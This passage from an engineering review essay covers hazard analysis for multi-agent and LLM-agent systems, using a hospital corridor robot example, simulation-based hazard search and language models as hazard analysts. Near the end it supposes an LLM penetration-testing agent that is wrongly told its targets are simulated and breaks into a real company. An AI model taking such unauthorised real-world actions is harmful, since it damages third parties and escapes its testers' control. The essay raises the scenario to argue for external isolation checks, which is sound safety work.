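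The survey also found too little evidence from large projects. A typical agent case study took a few people some months, whereas an industrial project may employ tens or hundreds of people full time. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández wanted better tools, realistic trials and cost comparisons with ordinary methods. They cited one industrial exception, a warehouse transport system that Danny Weyns developed with the company Egemin between 2004 and 2007. One of its lessons was to fit agent methods into mainstream software engineering. This lesson favours safety processes such as SACE that run alongside whatever design method a company already uses.

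### Two robots and a dispatcher

An invented example shows how much the choice of description affects the analysis. Robots A and B carry samples and medicines through a hospital corridor that is 20 metres long and too narrow for them to pass each other. A human dispatcher at a desk near one end assigns the deliveries, gives each robot permission to enter and can order it to stop. A robot reports when it has left the corridor. If one gets stuck, the dispatcher walks in and frees it. The losses are injury and a delivery that arrives damaged or too late.

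A description by roles has a courier role, with an activity for crossing the corridor and protocols for requesting entry and reporting exit, and a dispatcher role that assigns deliveries and permits entry. A description by goals lists what the system should achieve: each robot delivers on time, the dispatcher clears the queue, and only one robot is in the corridor. A description by control relations shows the dispatcher's commands to the robots and the exit reports and screen positions the dispatcher receives.

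| Hazard | Roles | Goals | Control relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops inside and blocks a patient's bed | "Halt", applied to crossing | Visible only if someone wrote a goal of keeping the corridor clear | Visible when the analyst asks why a command to move has no effect |
| Both robots are inside because A reported its exit too early | "Timing", applied to the report | An obstacle to having one robot inside | False feedback to the dispatcher |
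| Both robots are inside because the dispatcher hurried to clear a backlog | No prompt | A conflict between two goals | The unsafe permission is visible, but not the motive |
| A drives off while the dispatcher is freeing it | No prompt | No prompt | A has no feedback about the person beside it |
| The order to stop comes too late | No prompt, because the schema omits the order | No prompt | A late command |

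The entry for the early report assumes that the analyst applies the guide words to protocols as well as activities. The table shows only the hazards that each description would itself prompt, though an experienced analyst might think of all five with any of the descriptions.

In the last hazard, suppose B enters from the far end when A is halfway through, and both travel at 1 metre per second. They are 10 metres apart and close at 2 metres per second, so they collide after 5 seconds. If the dispatcher's screen updates every 10 seconds, the robots may collide before it shows that both are inside. The stop order therefore can't be relied on to prevent the collision, and the robots need to detect each other.

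### The dispatcher as agent and as environment

In the table, the dispatcher is an agent with goals, information and reasons for acting. Suppose the analyst instead defines the system as the two robots and treats the dispatcher as part of the environment. In a Gaia model, the dispatcher might then be represented only as a variable, `entryGranted`, that the robots read. The analyst can still use the guide words for data to ask what happens if the value is wrong, late, absent or duplicated, which is enough to show that both robots might be in the corridor at once.

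Three of the hazards disappear, however. The variable has no backlog to clear, so nobody asks why a permission might come early. No one in the model reads the screen, so its slow updates no longer matter. A also cannot injure a variable, so the danger to a person freeing a stuck robot is gone unless the analyst lists people in the corridor separately. What remains of the dispatcher is an assumption:

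entryGranted(B) ⇒ A is not in the corridor

When the dispatcher is an agent, the same line is a duty, and the analyst asks what information and equipment it requires. One answer is a sensor at each end of the corridor, with software that refuses to let B in until A has passed the sensor at the far end. The designers should not simply tell the dispatcher never to hurry. Mylopoulos (2019), one of the developers of Tropos, notes in lecture slides that designers must fully prescribe software agents but can only partly describe human ones.

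AgentLink's definitions do not make clear whether the dispatcher is an agent or part of the environment. The dispatcher meets all four conditions for an agent, but the robots also interact with the dispatcher, which makes the dispatcher part of their environment. A safety analysis should include the dispatcher in both roles, as Ribeiro's insulin pump diagram does with the patient, because the dispatcher makes decisions and can also be hit by a robot.

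### When members and roles change

The corridor has a fixed set of participants, but many systems gain and lose members while they run. Engineering X, a programme founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, contrasts a city metro, whose participants are known in advance, with systems that nobody planned as a whole. Its example of an unplanned system is the supply of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, which companies joined and left with no central authority in charge. People sometimes discover such a system only when it fails.

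Faulkner and Nicholson (2023), in *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, expect software agents to take over roles that human users have held. They ask how engineers can assure the safety of one such agent, and then of several that interact, and they consider both single-point and common-cause failures. In the corridor example, if a program replaces the dispatcher, it becomes a single point of failure because both robots depend on it. A backup copy would share its bugs, so both copies could fail from a common cause.

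Analysing every possible arrangement of members soon becomes impractical. Six agents that can each hold any one of four roles have 4⁶ = 4,096 arrangements. It is much cheaper to analyse the changes themselves, by asking three questions about each role:

| Question | Answer for the dispatcher role |
|---|---|
| What if a new agent takes over? | The new dispatcher does not know that A is inside and lets B in |
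| What if nobody holds the role? | An urgent sample waits at the door |
| What if two agents hold it at once? | Each lets a different robot in |

Four roles then need 12 questions, however many agents there are. The answers lead to rules for the group, such as that exactly one agent may act as dispatcher and that a handover must include a list of the robots inside. FAML helps because it separates the definition of an agent or organisation from the agents that are running, so an analyst can study the definitions and the permitted changes without knowing which agents will be running.

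This works only while someone controls who may join. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by a single organisation from federated and open ones. According to its published summary, organisations lose control as they move towards open systems, and failures become more widespread and harder to contain. If a courier company's robot enters the hospital, the hospital can require it to obey the corridor sensors but may not know how it chooses its route. The analyst should then assume the robot could move in any way its motors allow, and protect people on that basis.

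### Agents whose role is a prompt

In an LLM agent, the role may be a few paragraphs of easily edited instructions. Programmers build an agent to fit its role schema, whereas a prompt is an input that the language model may follow badly. The quality of the instructions matters. Cemri and colleagues (2025), as summarised in an Agents4Science lecture, identified 14 common ways in which systems of LLM agents fail, and one of their three groups covers roles, specifications and state. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, warns that a badly defined objective can lead an agent to optimise the wrong measure. It also treats memory as a separate component, which further complicates the definition because an agent with the same prompt may behave differently once it has stored something new.

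Some of these systems also create subagents while they run. AI Engineer, a website for developers, describes Medic, a system that diagnoses failed data-processing jobs. One subagent examines charts and returns a summary, and the parent agent bases its diagnosis on that summary without seeing the full analysis. In STPA terms the summary is feedback, and an analyst can ask what the parent would do if the summary omitted a chart that mattered to the diagnosis. The analyst can ask this without knowing in advance which subagents the system will create.

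For the boundary, it is safer to rely on what the surrounding software permits than on what the prompt requests. Let P(x) be the set of actions that agent x is able to take. Suppose a program outside the language model enforces the rule

P(subagent) ⊆ P(parent)

every time an agent creates another. A subagent's own subagents are then bound in the same way, so no descendant can do anything outside P(first agent), and the analyst can study that one set before the system starts. If agents can also pick up new tools while running, the set has to include every tool they could obtain. The rule limits the kinds of action but not their number or order. Twenty subagents that may each send one harmless message can still flood a hospital's pagers.

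Suppose an LLM agent replaces the human dispatcher and is instructed by its prompt to let in one robot at a time. If it creates a subagent for urgent deliveries, both may call the tool that grants entry, which is the case of two agents holding one role. If the tool itself rejects every request while the sensors show a robot inside, the rule holds regardless of the prompt or the number of agents.

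In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) argue for designing whole systems in this spirit, by limiting each agent's information, resources and authority and connecting the agents through explicit interfaces. Michael Wooldridge, who helped to create Gaia, is a co-author. Such a system would be far easier to describe than one whose agents can do anything, but this is a position paper, and the benefit for hazard analysis has not yet been measured.

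Vocabulary is also a problem again. The Digital Twin Consortium launched a "periodic table" of agent capabilities, with six categories and four maturity levels, to address confusion in the market. The table may help buyers compare products, but a hazard analyst also needs to know what a product is connected to.

### Must a common definition come first?

The main argument for agreeing on definitions first is reuse. A failure table for a Gaia role is of little use to a team that works in Tropos, and a regulator cannot easily compare it with a table for a Tropos design. With a common metamodel, researchers could add safety concepts once and every method could use them. In *A Security-Aware Metamodel for Multi-Agent Systems (MAS)* (2009), Beydoun and colleagues did something similar for security, extending FAML with security requirements for the whole system and for single agents. They did this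 because developers usually considered security only after finishing the design. An extension for safety could add hazards, safety requirements and the links between them.

Engineers have nevertheless analysed aircraft, insulin pumps and delivery robots for years without an agreed definition of an agent. An analysis needs only a description adequate for the hazards it covers, and engineers can check several partial descriptions against one another. In the corridor example, the control diagram contains an order to stop, but the courier's role schema has no protocol for receiving one. The engineers learn before anyone writes the program that either the diagram is wrong or the schema is incomplete. INGENIAS automates part of this checking. Designers using it describe a system from five viewpoints, and its software reports inconsistencies, such as two views assigning the same task to different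 roles. Hall-May and Kelly's three viewpoints serve a similar purpose for group rules.

Requiring a description to be "adequate to its hazards" is somewhat circular, since nobody knows all the hazards beforehand. Analysts can partly avoid this problem by starting from losses and extending the description whenever a possible cause lies outside it. If the loss is injury, they should ask who walks through the corridor, which brings cleaners and visitors into the model even though they have no role in the deliveries. But descriptions by the same team tend to omit the same things, so all three may leave out the cleaners and still agree with one another.

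Cross-checking also requires common terms, because nobody can compare two diagrams without knowing that "courier" in one means "robot" in the other. A project glossary is enough for that, and it can be stricter than FAML. It can state, for instance, that a robot counts as inside the corridor until its rear wheels have passed the sensor. On present evidence, it is sensible for each project to agree on its own terms without waiting for the field to do so. A common metamodel would still be valuable for exchanging tools and results, but two decades of work have not produced a definition that the main methods use.

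### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test this. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández mention an attempt to develop one system with four agent methods, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's trial with students shows how to compare hazard analyses. Researchers could combine these approaches by giving 24 teams of three the same documents for a real fleet of hospital robots and the same amount of time. Half the teams would use a common metamodel, and the others would write their own glossary. Within each half, six teams would each produce a single description, and the other six would each produce three partial descriptions and check them against each other.

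Reviewers who did not know which approach each team had used would merge the findings, remove duplicates and add hazards known from the fleet's incident records. The main measure would be the share of serious hazards that each team found. A second measure would be how closely teams in the same group agreed, since a consistent definition should lead to consistent results.

The researchers should then change the system, perhaps by adding a third robot and replacing the dispatcher with an LLM agent, and hand each analysis to a new team to update. If the metamodel raises the share of hazards found in the first round, that is a good reason to settle definitions before analysis begins. If cross-checking raises that share and the metamodel adds little, project glossaries are enough. If the metamodel helps only after the handover, a team could start without one but should translate its work into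 common terms before anyone else has to maintain it.

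## How much can be foreseen before the agents run?

A hazard analysis with consistent terms can still miss dangers that appear only once the agents are running. One view is that interaction, learning and changing surroundings produce hazards that no design document shows. The opposing view is that most such hazards follow from assumptions that a designer could have written down and checked. Which view is right affects how a project should divide its effort among analysis on paper, simulation, and monitoring after deployment.

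### The case for surprise

Suppose the two hospital robots learn from experience which routes are fastest. Each finds that the narrow corridor is slow when the other is using it, so both start taking a side passage where patients practise walking after surgery. Both robots deliver faster than before, and nothing has failed. The role schemas, the goal model and the control diagram may all be accurate, but none of them includes the passage.

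According to Faulkner and Nicholson, such surprises arise because the parts of a complex system depend on one another, compete, and interact with their environment, which makes the system's behaviour hard to model. Here the robots compete for the corridor, and the danger comes from how each responds. Nobody can list every situation in advance either, because each added robot multiplies the combinations.

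The robots' surroundings can also change. If the hospital moves its walking exercises into the passage a year after the robots arrive, an analysis that was correct at the start becomes wrong without any change to the software.

### The case for written assumptions

The opposing case is that many accidents can each be traced to one false assumption. The anti-theft device that stranded the ferries was built on the assumption that a car moving with its engine off is being stolen. The Mars Polar Lander's software treated a signal from the legs as proof that they were on the ground. The hospital robots were assumed to use only the main corridor. Once someone writes that down, an analyst can ask what keeps the robots there and find that nothing does. The designers can then remove the passage from the robots' map without having to predict what the robots will learn.

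McDermid and colleagues argue that existing safety engineering processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception or decisions.

The weakness of this case is that it relies on hindsight. The failed assumption is easy to name after an accident, but beforehand it is one of many, such as level floors, working lights and honest staff, and nobody can check them all. Writing down assumptions is therefore of little use without a way to find the dangerous ones. Obstacle analysis helps with assumptions that support a stated goal. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Ireland, Innes and colleagues, 2023) combines parts of STPA with formal modelling and simulation to look for accidents caused by flawed assumptions about a system's surroundings. The method is so far only a proof of concept, illustrated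 with a simple car door lock.

Designers cannot check some assumptions by reading, such as the assumption that an aircraft will turn in time. They can test these in simulation before running the agents in the world.

### Searching for accidents in simulation

Researchers at York have developed this idea furthest for systems of many agents. *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006) starts from the problem that nobody knows in advance which of a system's many measurable features matter for safety. It uses machine learning to search simulation results for possible causes of accidents, with a military system as the case study. Alexander's 2007 doctoral thesis and a 2013 journal article by Alexander and Kelly also cover simulation for this kind of hazard analysis.

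The method has five steps:

1. **Build the model.** Engineers turn an existing description of the system into simulated agents and choose the accidents that concern them, such as collisions.
2. **List the deviations.** These are things that could go differently from the plan, such as an aircraft losing its radio. Engineers find them partly by applying five guide words to the six parts of a generic agent.
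3. **Run the missions.** The simulator tries different combinations of deviations and logs what every agent does.
4. **Learn rules.** A program builds a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the runs according to whether a given deviation was present. A typical rule might be that aircraft 1 collides with aircraft 2 when aircraft 1 has lost its radio.
5. **Trace the causes.** Another program works backwards through the log of one accident to show which event led to which.

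The fifth step is necessary because a rule links a deviation to an accident without showing how they are connected. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft mistakes a civilian car for a tank, and a drone destroys the car. The trace could show that the drone received the report, adopted the goal of destroying the target, chose an air strike and dropped a bomb. An engineer can then see where a second check would have stopped the attack. The method can also find accidents in which every agent behaves normally, because some simulation runs contain no deviations.

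With *n* possible deviations there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 20 deviations give more than a million. The York method runs only the combinations whose estimated probability is above a cut-off, and borrows a figure of 10⁻⁷ per year of operation from the nuclear industry. To see how much this saves, suppose that each of the 20 deviations has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in a mission, and that the cut-off is 1 in 10 million per mission. Any two together have a probability of about 10⁻⁶, which is above the cut-off, but three have a probability of 10⁻⁹. This leaves

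1 + 20 + 190 = 211 combinations.

The calculation assumes that the deviations are independent. If one network fault can silence three aircraft at once, that combination has a probability nearer 1 in 1,000, and the cut-off would wrongly remove it. Engineers therefore have to list the network fault as a separate deviation, but guide words applied to one agent at a time may not prompt them to do so.

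The researchers tried the method on two cases, one invented and one supplied by industry, and found hazards in both that they considered interesting. This shows that the method can produce plausible hazards, but not that ordinary analysis would have missed them. The researchers also wanted a trial in a real development project.

Engineers can also use simulation to test a group's safety policy, as Alexander, Hall-May and two colleagues proposed in 2005. The engineers translate the policy into rules that a program can interpret, make the simulated agents follow them, and see whether accidents still happen. To test the rule that the artillery must not fire on the infantry's last known location, they could vary the time between location reports and count how often shells land near soldiers. They could also count how often the rule stops the artillery from firing at all, which is hard to estimate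 from the text of a rule.

### What the simulator leaves out

A simulation can miss a hazard because its runs never reach a dangerous situation that the model contains, and more computing time may help with this. More runs won't help if the model lacks something that exists in the real world. For example, if the simulated hospital has no patients in the side passage, the simulation will never show a robot hitting one there. People's decisions are especially hard to simulate. A soldier who expects an attack may fire at a vehicle they would ignore on a quiet day.

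The York researchers propose using the method to find hazards, not to prove that none remain. Finding one real hazard that other methods missed would justify the search, even if several others were unrealistic, as long as investigating the false ones did not take too much effort. This is reasonable, but it means that a simulation without accidents is weak evidence of safety. Engineers who watch a realistic animation may believe otherwise, and those who see a neat causal trace may be less likely to look for a second explanation.

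Engineers who use simulation as evidence of safety have to meet a higher standard. Lesage and Alexander, who studied robots that work beside people, point out that engineers must ensure, as part of the safety case, that the simulated environment is representative. This requires measurements from the real workplace, which may not exist yet when the design is new.

Later York projects searched for dangerous situations more directly. Alexander worked with Clegg on searching air traffic sectors for risk, and with Zou and McDermid on testing how drones avoid collisions. The drone work used evolutionary search, which keeps the simulated encounters that come closest to an accident and varies them to find worse ones. This can find rare combinations much faster than trying them in order, but it can also produce encounters that are dangerous only because of errors in the simulator, so engineers have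 to check whether the worst ones could really happen.

### When agents change their own behaviour

Learning seems to be the hardest case to analyse at the design stage, because the behaviour does not exist yet. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) shows that analysts can still do a good deal. A self-adaptive system changes its behaviour or structure in response to changes in itself or its environment. Diemert and Weber divide such a system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which alters the managed one. The managing system monitors conditions, analyses them, plans a change and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge.

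They criticise most earlier methods for examining only the managed system and assuming that the managing system makes its changes correctly. In their version of STPA, the managing system's parts are controllers too, and the store of knowledge is a process model that can be wrong. The analyst also sorts each kind of change by how it affects safety:

| Type | Possible changes | What designers can establish beforehand | What remains to check during operation |
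|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that affect safety functions | The changes do not interfere with those functions | That monitoring itself does not interfere, for example by using too much processor time |
| I | Options from a fixed list, each safe in all the conditions the system might meet | Every option is safe | That the chosen option is on the list |
| II | Options from a fixed list, each safe only in certain conditions | The conditions for each option | That the conditions hold now |
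| III | Options that are unknown, or that nobody can show to be safe in advance | How the process of choosing could go wrong, and a safe state to fall back on | The safety of each new option |

How much designers can foresee therefore depends partly on what they allow to change. Hospital robots that choose among approved routes are Type I. If some routes are safe only when no patients are exercising, the robots are Type II. Robots that invent their own routes are Type III. A hospital that finds Type III too hard to analyse can restrict the robots to a list of approved routes, though some deliveries will be slower.

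Diemert and Weber's simplest example is a water heater that adjusts its own controller. It is Type II because the managing system picks from a fixed set of controller settings, and whether a setting is safe depends on current conditions. In one unsafe control action, the monitor updates the inflow rate too late, so the system chooses a setting for the wrong conditions and the water overheats.

An analyst can turn this into a condition for the heater to check while it runs. Let q_min be the lowest flow at which a strong setting is safe, r the fastest rate at which the flow can fall, and d the total delay from taking a reading to switching to a weaker setting. The heater may use the strong setting only while the measured flow q satisfies

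q ≥ q_min + r · d

Suppose the setting is safe above 4 litres per minute, the flow can fall by 1 litre per minute every second, and the delay is 3 seconds. The heater then needs a reading of at least 7 litres per minute. If no reading arrives, it must assume the flow is too low and switch to the weaker setting. The designers do not know when anyone will turn down a tap, but they know before installation what the heater must check and how much margin it needs.

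One Type III example is a sensor network that reports incidents to security staff. In one scenario, radio interference weakens some links, and the managing system cannot find a configuration that satisfies all its conflicting goals for the network, so it produces no plan. Some sensors stay cut off, and the staff never hear about an incident. The analyst could find this hazard by asking what happens when the managing system produces no plan, without predicting the interference or the configurations. One possible requirement is a fallback configuration that prioritizes incident reports and warns the staff that the network is degraded.

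Diemert and Weber found 82 unsafe control actions across the water heater, the sensor network and an underwater vehicle, and proposed 113 mitigations. This shows that analysts can apply the method, but nobody has checked the findings against the behaviour of the real systems. Diemert and Weber did not test whether other analysts would get similar results, and they acknowledge that their version may find no more than ordinary STPA. Their version also assumes that the managing system has the structure described above, which a single neural network that learns from experience lacks.

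### Turning assumptions into things to monitor

The water heater's condition came from an unsafe control action. Conditions can also come from a safety case, which contains predictions about how the system will behave and where it will work. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, observe that engineers often monitor whatever information is available or rely on their own judgement. They propose searching the safety case systematically for arguments against its claims and using these to derive what the system must monitor. Each monitor is then linked to a claim, so a reviewer can see which claims have no monitor.

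For the hospital robots, part of the result might look like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Assumption in the safety case | What to monitor | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The robots stay out of the patients' passage | Each robot's position | Stop the robot and call the dispatcher |
| The dispatcher sees current positions | The age of the latest report | Give no new permission to enter the corridor |
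| Only two robots use the corridor | The number of robots registered | Keep the third robot out until analysts have studied it |
| Few visitors use the corridor in the morning | The number of people that the robots detect | Slow down, and review the timetable |

Monitoring helps only if it leaves enough time to act. A monitor that receives the robots' positions too rarely may detect a collision only after it happens. In that case, the designers need a physical barrier or a sensor on the robot.

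An assumption can also be false from the start. Suppose engineers test how well an LLM agent can break into computer systems. They tell it that everything it can reach is a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The agent could then break into a real company's system while following its instructions exactly.

At the design stage, engineers would expose the false assumption by asking, "How will we know if the agent can reach a real system, and what will stop it?" Instructing the model is not enough, because the testers only pass on what they believe and get no feedback about the network. A separate program would work better if it checked for outside connections before and during each test and halted the test when it found one. Nobody would have to predict what the agent will try to do. But asking the question does not show how the agent would treat evidence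 that contradicts its instructions. To learn that, engineers have to run experiments in an environment they have checked is isolated.

### Where researchers have looked

Research on LLM agents has concentrated on testing what developers have built, and much less on working out what they should require. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, surveyed 355 papers and recorded which stages of development each one contributed to:

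| Stage | Papers | Share of the 355 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | 215 | 61% |
| Architecture and design | 127 | 36% |
| Implementation and integration | 76 | 21% |
| Maintenance and evolution | 49 | 14% |
| Requirements | 26 | 7% |

The shares total more than 100% because a paper can contribute to several stages. Only 11 papers dealt with requirements alone. The counts cover papers with evidence of publication or acceptance, and Ge and colleagues left another 1,043 relevant preprints out of the main set. The true balance could therefore be somewhat different, but the selection of papers is unlikely to explain a gap of eight to one.

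The requirements papers also focus more on enforcing safety rules than on finding them. Several describe programs that check whether an agent has obeyed a rule that someone else supplied. Ge and colleagues discuss the calendar agent of Doshi and colleagues as an example of deriving rules from hazards, but note that it has not yet been studied with developers or tested in real workflows.

Design documents for these agents may also give an analyst little information. Ge and colleagues cite a study of 878 written skills for cybersecurity agents, only 19% of which contained signs of a worked example. To build an initial check for a small subset of the skills, the researcher had to recover missing details from the accompanying code. If an analyst has to infer what an agent should do, inferring what its designers assumed will be even harder.

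There are few requirements papers because few people have tried early analysis on LLM agents and measured the results. This literature therefore doesn't show whether early analysis works or fails.

### Can language models find the hazards?

If language models could carry out hazard analysis well, a small team could examine far more assumptions than it can now. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, tested ChatGPT and Gemini as analysts working alone. Each model applied STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in different activities combine. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely. But neither model used systems thinking or built on its answers to earlier prompts. Both are serious faults in an STPA analyst, because each step of STPA depends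 on the one before.

Better software around the model can fix some of this. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, describes a tool in which a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The program also flags faults such as vague requirements and blocks the final report until an engineer resolves them or records a reason for overriding the block. However, it creates entries only for controllers and commands that the model has already put in the control structure, so it cannot detect that the model has left out, for example, the person who frees a stuck robot.

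The test systems were an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing controller. With the same instructions and settings, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. No safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the additional entries were real dangers and how many were repetitions. According to the paper, the tool can also miss failures specific to a field or misjudge their severity, but how often is unknown for the same reason. The five models tested were all about a year old or older by then, so newer ones may do better.

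The tool also analysed itself. Its developers had derived eight principles for such tools, including logging every request to the model and recording which version answered. Two stronger models then analysed a description of the tool, and their answers covered all eight. Their answers also covered all eight for a separate tool that reviews program code, whose description mentioned neither logging nor versions. The instructions to the models already contained the eight principles, so a control test without any principles in the instructions is better evidence of foresight. In that test, two weaker models covered six of the eight in one run and an average of 4.7 over three runs. Both results rely on a keyword search, which can count a passing mention as a finding.

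Two further results affect how far such tools can be trusted. In an early experiment, coverage seemed to rise to all eight principles when the models had the fullest instructions, but the developers reported that this effect disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings. Coverage also varied with the length of the description. The models covered three principles with the original 227-word description, all eight with a 490-word version and four with a 66-word version. The shortest version left out one of the tool's components, and the models missed the principle that concerned it. A language model may therefore help most with assumptions already visible in the documents, and less with the missing facts that make surprises likely.

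### Comparing predictions with incidents

The dispute is about what proportion of the hazards that appear in operation an analyst could have identified beforehand. Diemert and Weber suggest comparing the causes an analysis predicts with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime, but they warn that such studies are difficult. Google may already have much of the necessary data for its own services, since it uses STPA and investigates its outages.

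For a fleet of hospital robots, several teams could analyse the same design before deployment. One could use role schemas, another STPA, a third simulation and a fourth a language model. Each would deposit a dated list of hazards, causes and assumptions that nobody could edit later. When something went wrong, reviewers who did not know which team had written which list would classify the event:

| What the list contains | Verdict |
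|---|---|
| The hazard and its cause | Foreseen |
| The hazard, but a different cause | Partly foreseen |
| Only the assumption that proved false | Stated but not followed up |
| None of these | Not foreseen |

A high share of events in the last row would support the argument that hazards surprise designers. If most events fell in the third row, designers would already be writing down the right assumptions but would need better ways to check them.

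Counting only accidents would underestimate how well every team predicted hazards. If a team predicts that two robots will meet in the corridor and the designers install a sensor that prevents it, that hazard never causes an accident, and the accidents that remain come mostly from hazards nobody predicted. The study therefore has to count near misses and every time a safeguard stops a robot. It also has to penalise vague predictions, since "a robot injures someone" would match almost anything. Reviewers could require each prediction to name the situation and the unsafe action, and report the length of each team's list beside its score.

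Such a study would also need many incidents. If a team foresaw half of 20 incidents, the uncertainty in that share would be about 22 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 for half of 100 incidents. A single hospital might take years to record 100, so several hospitals would have to use the same robots and report incidents in the same way.
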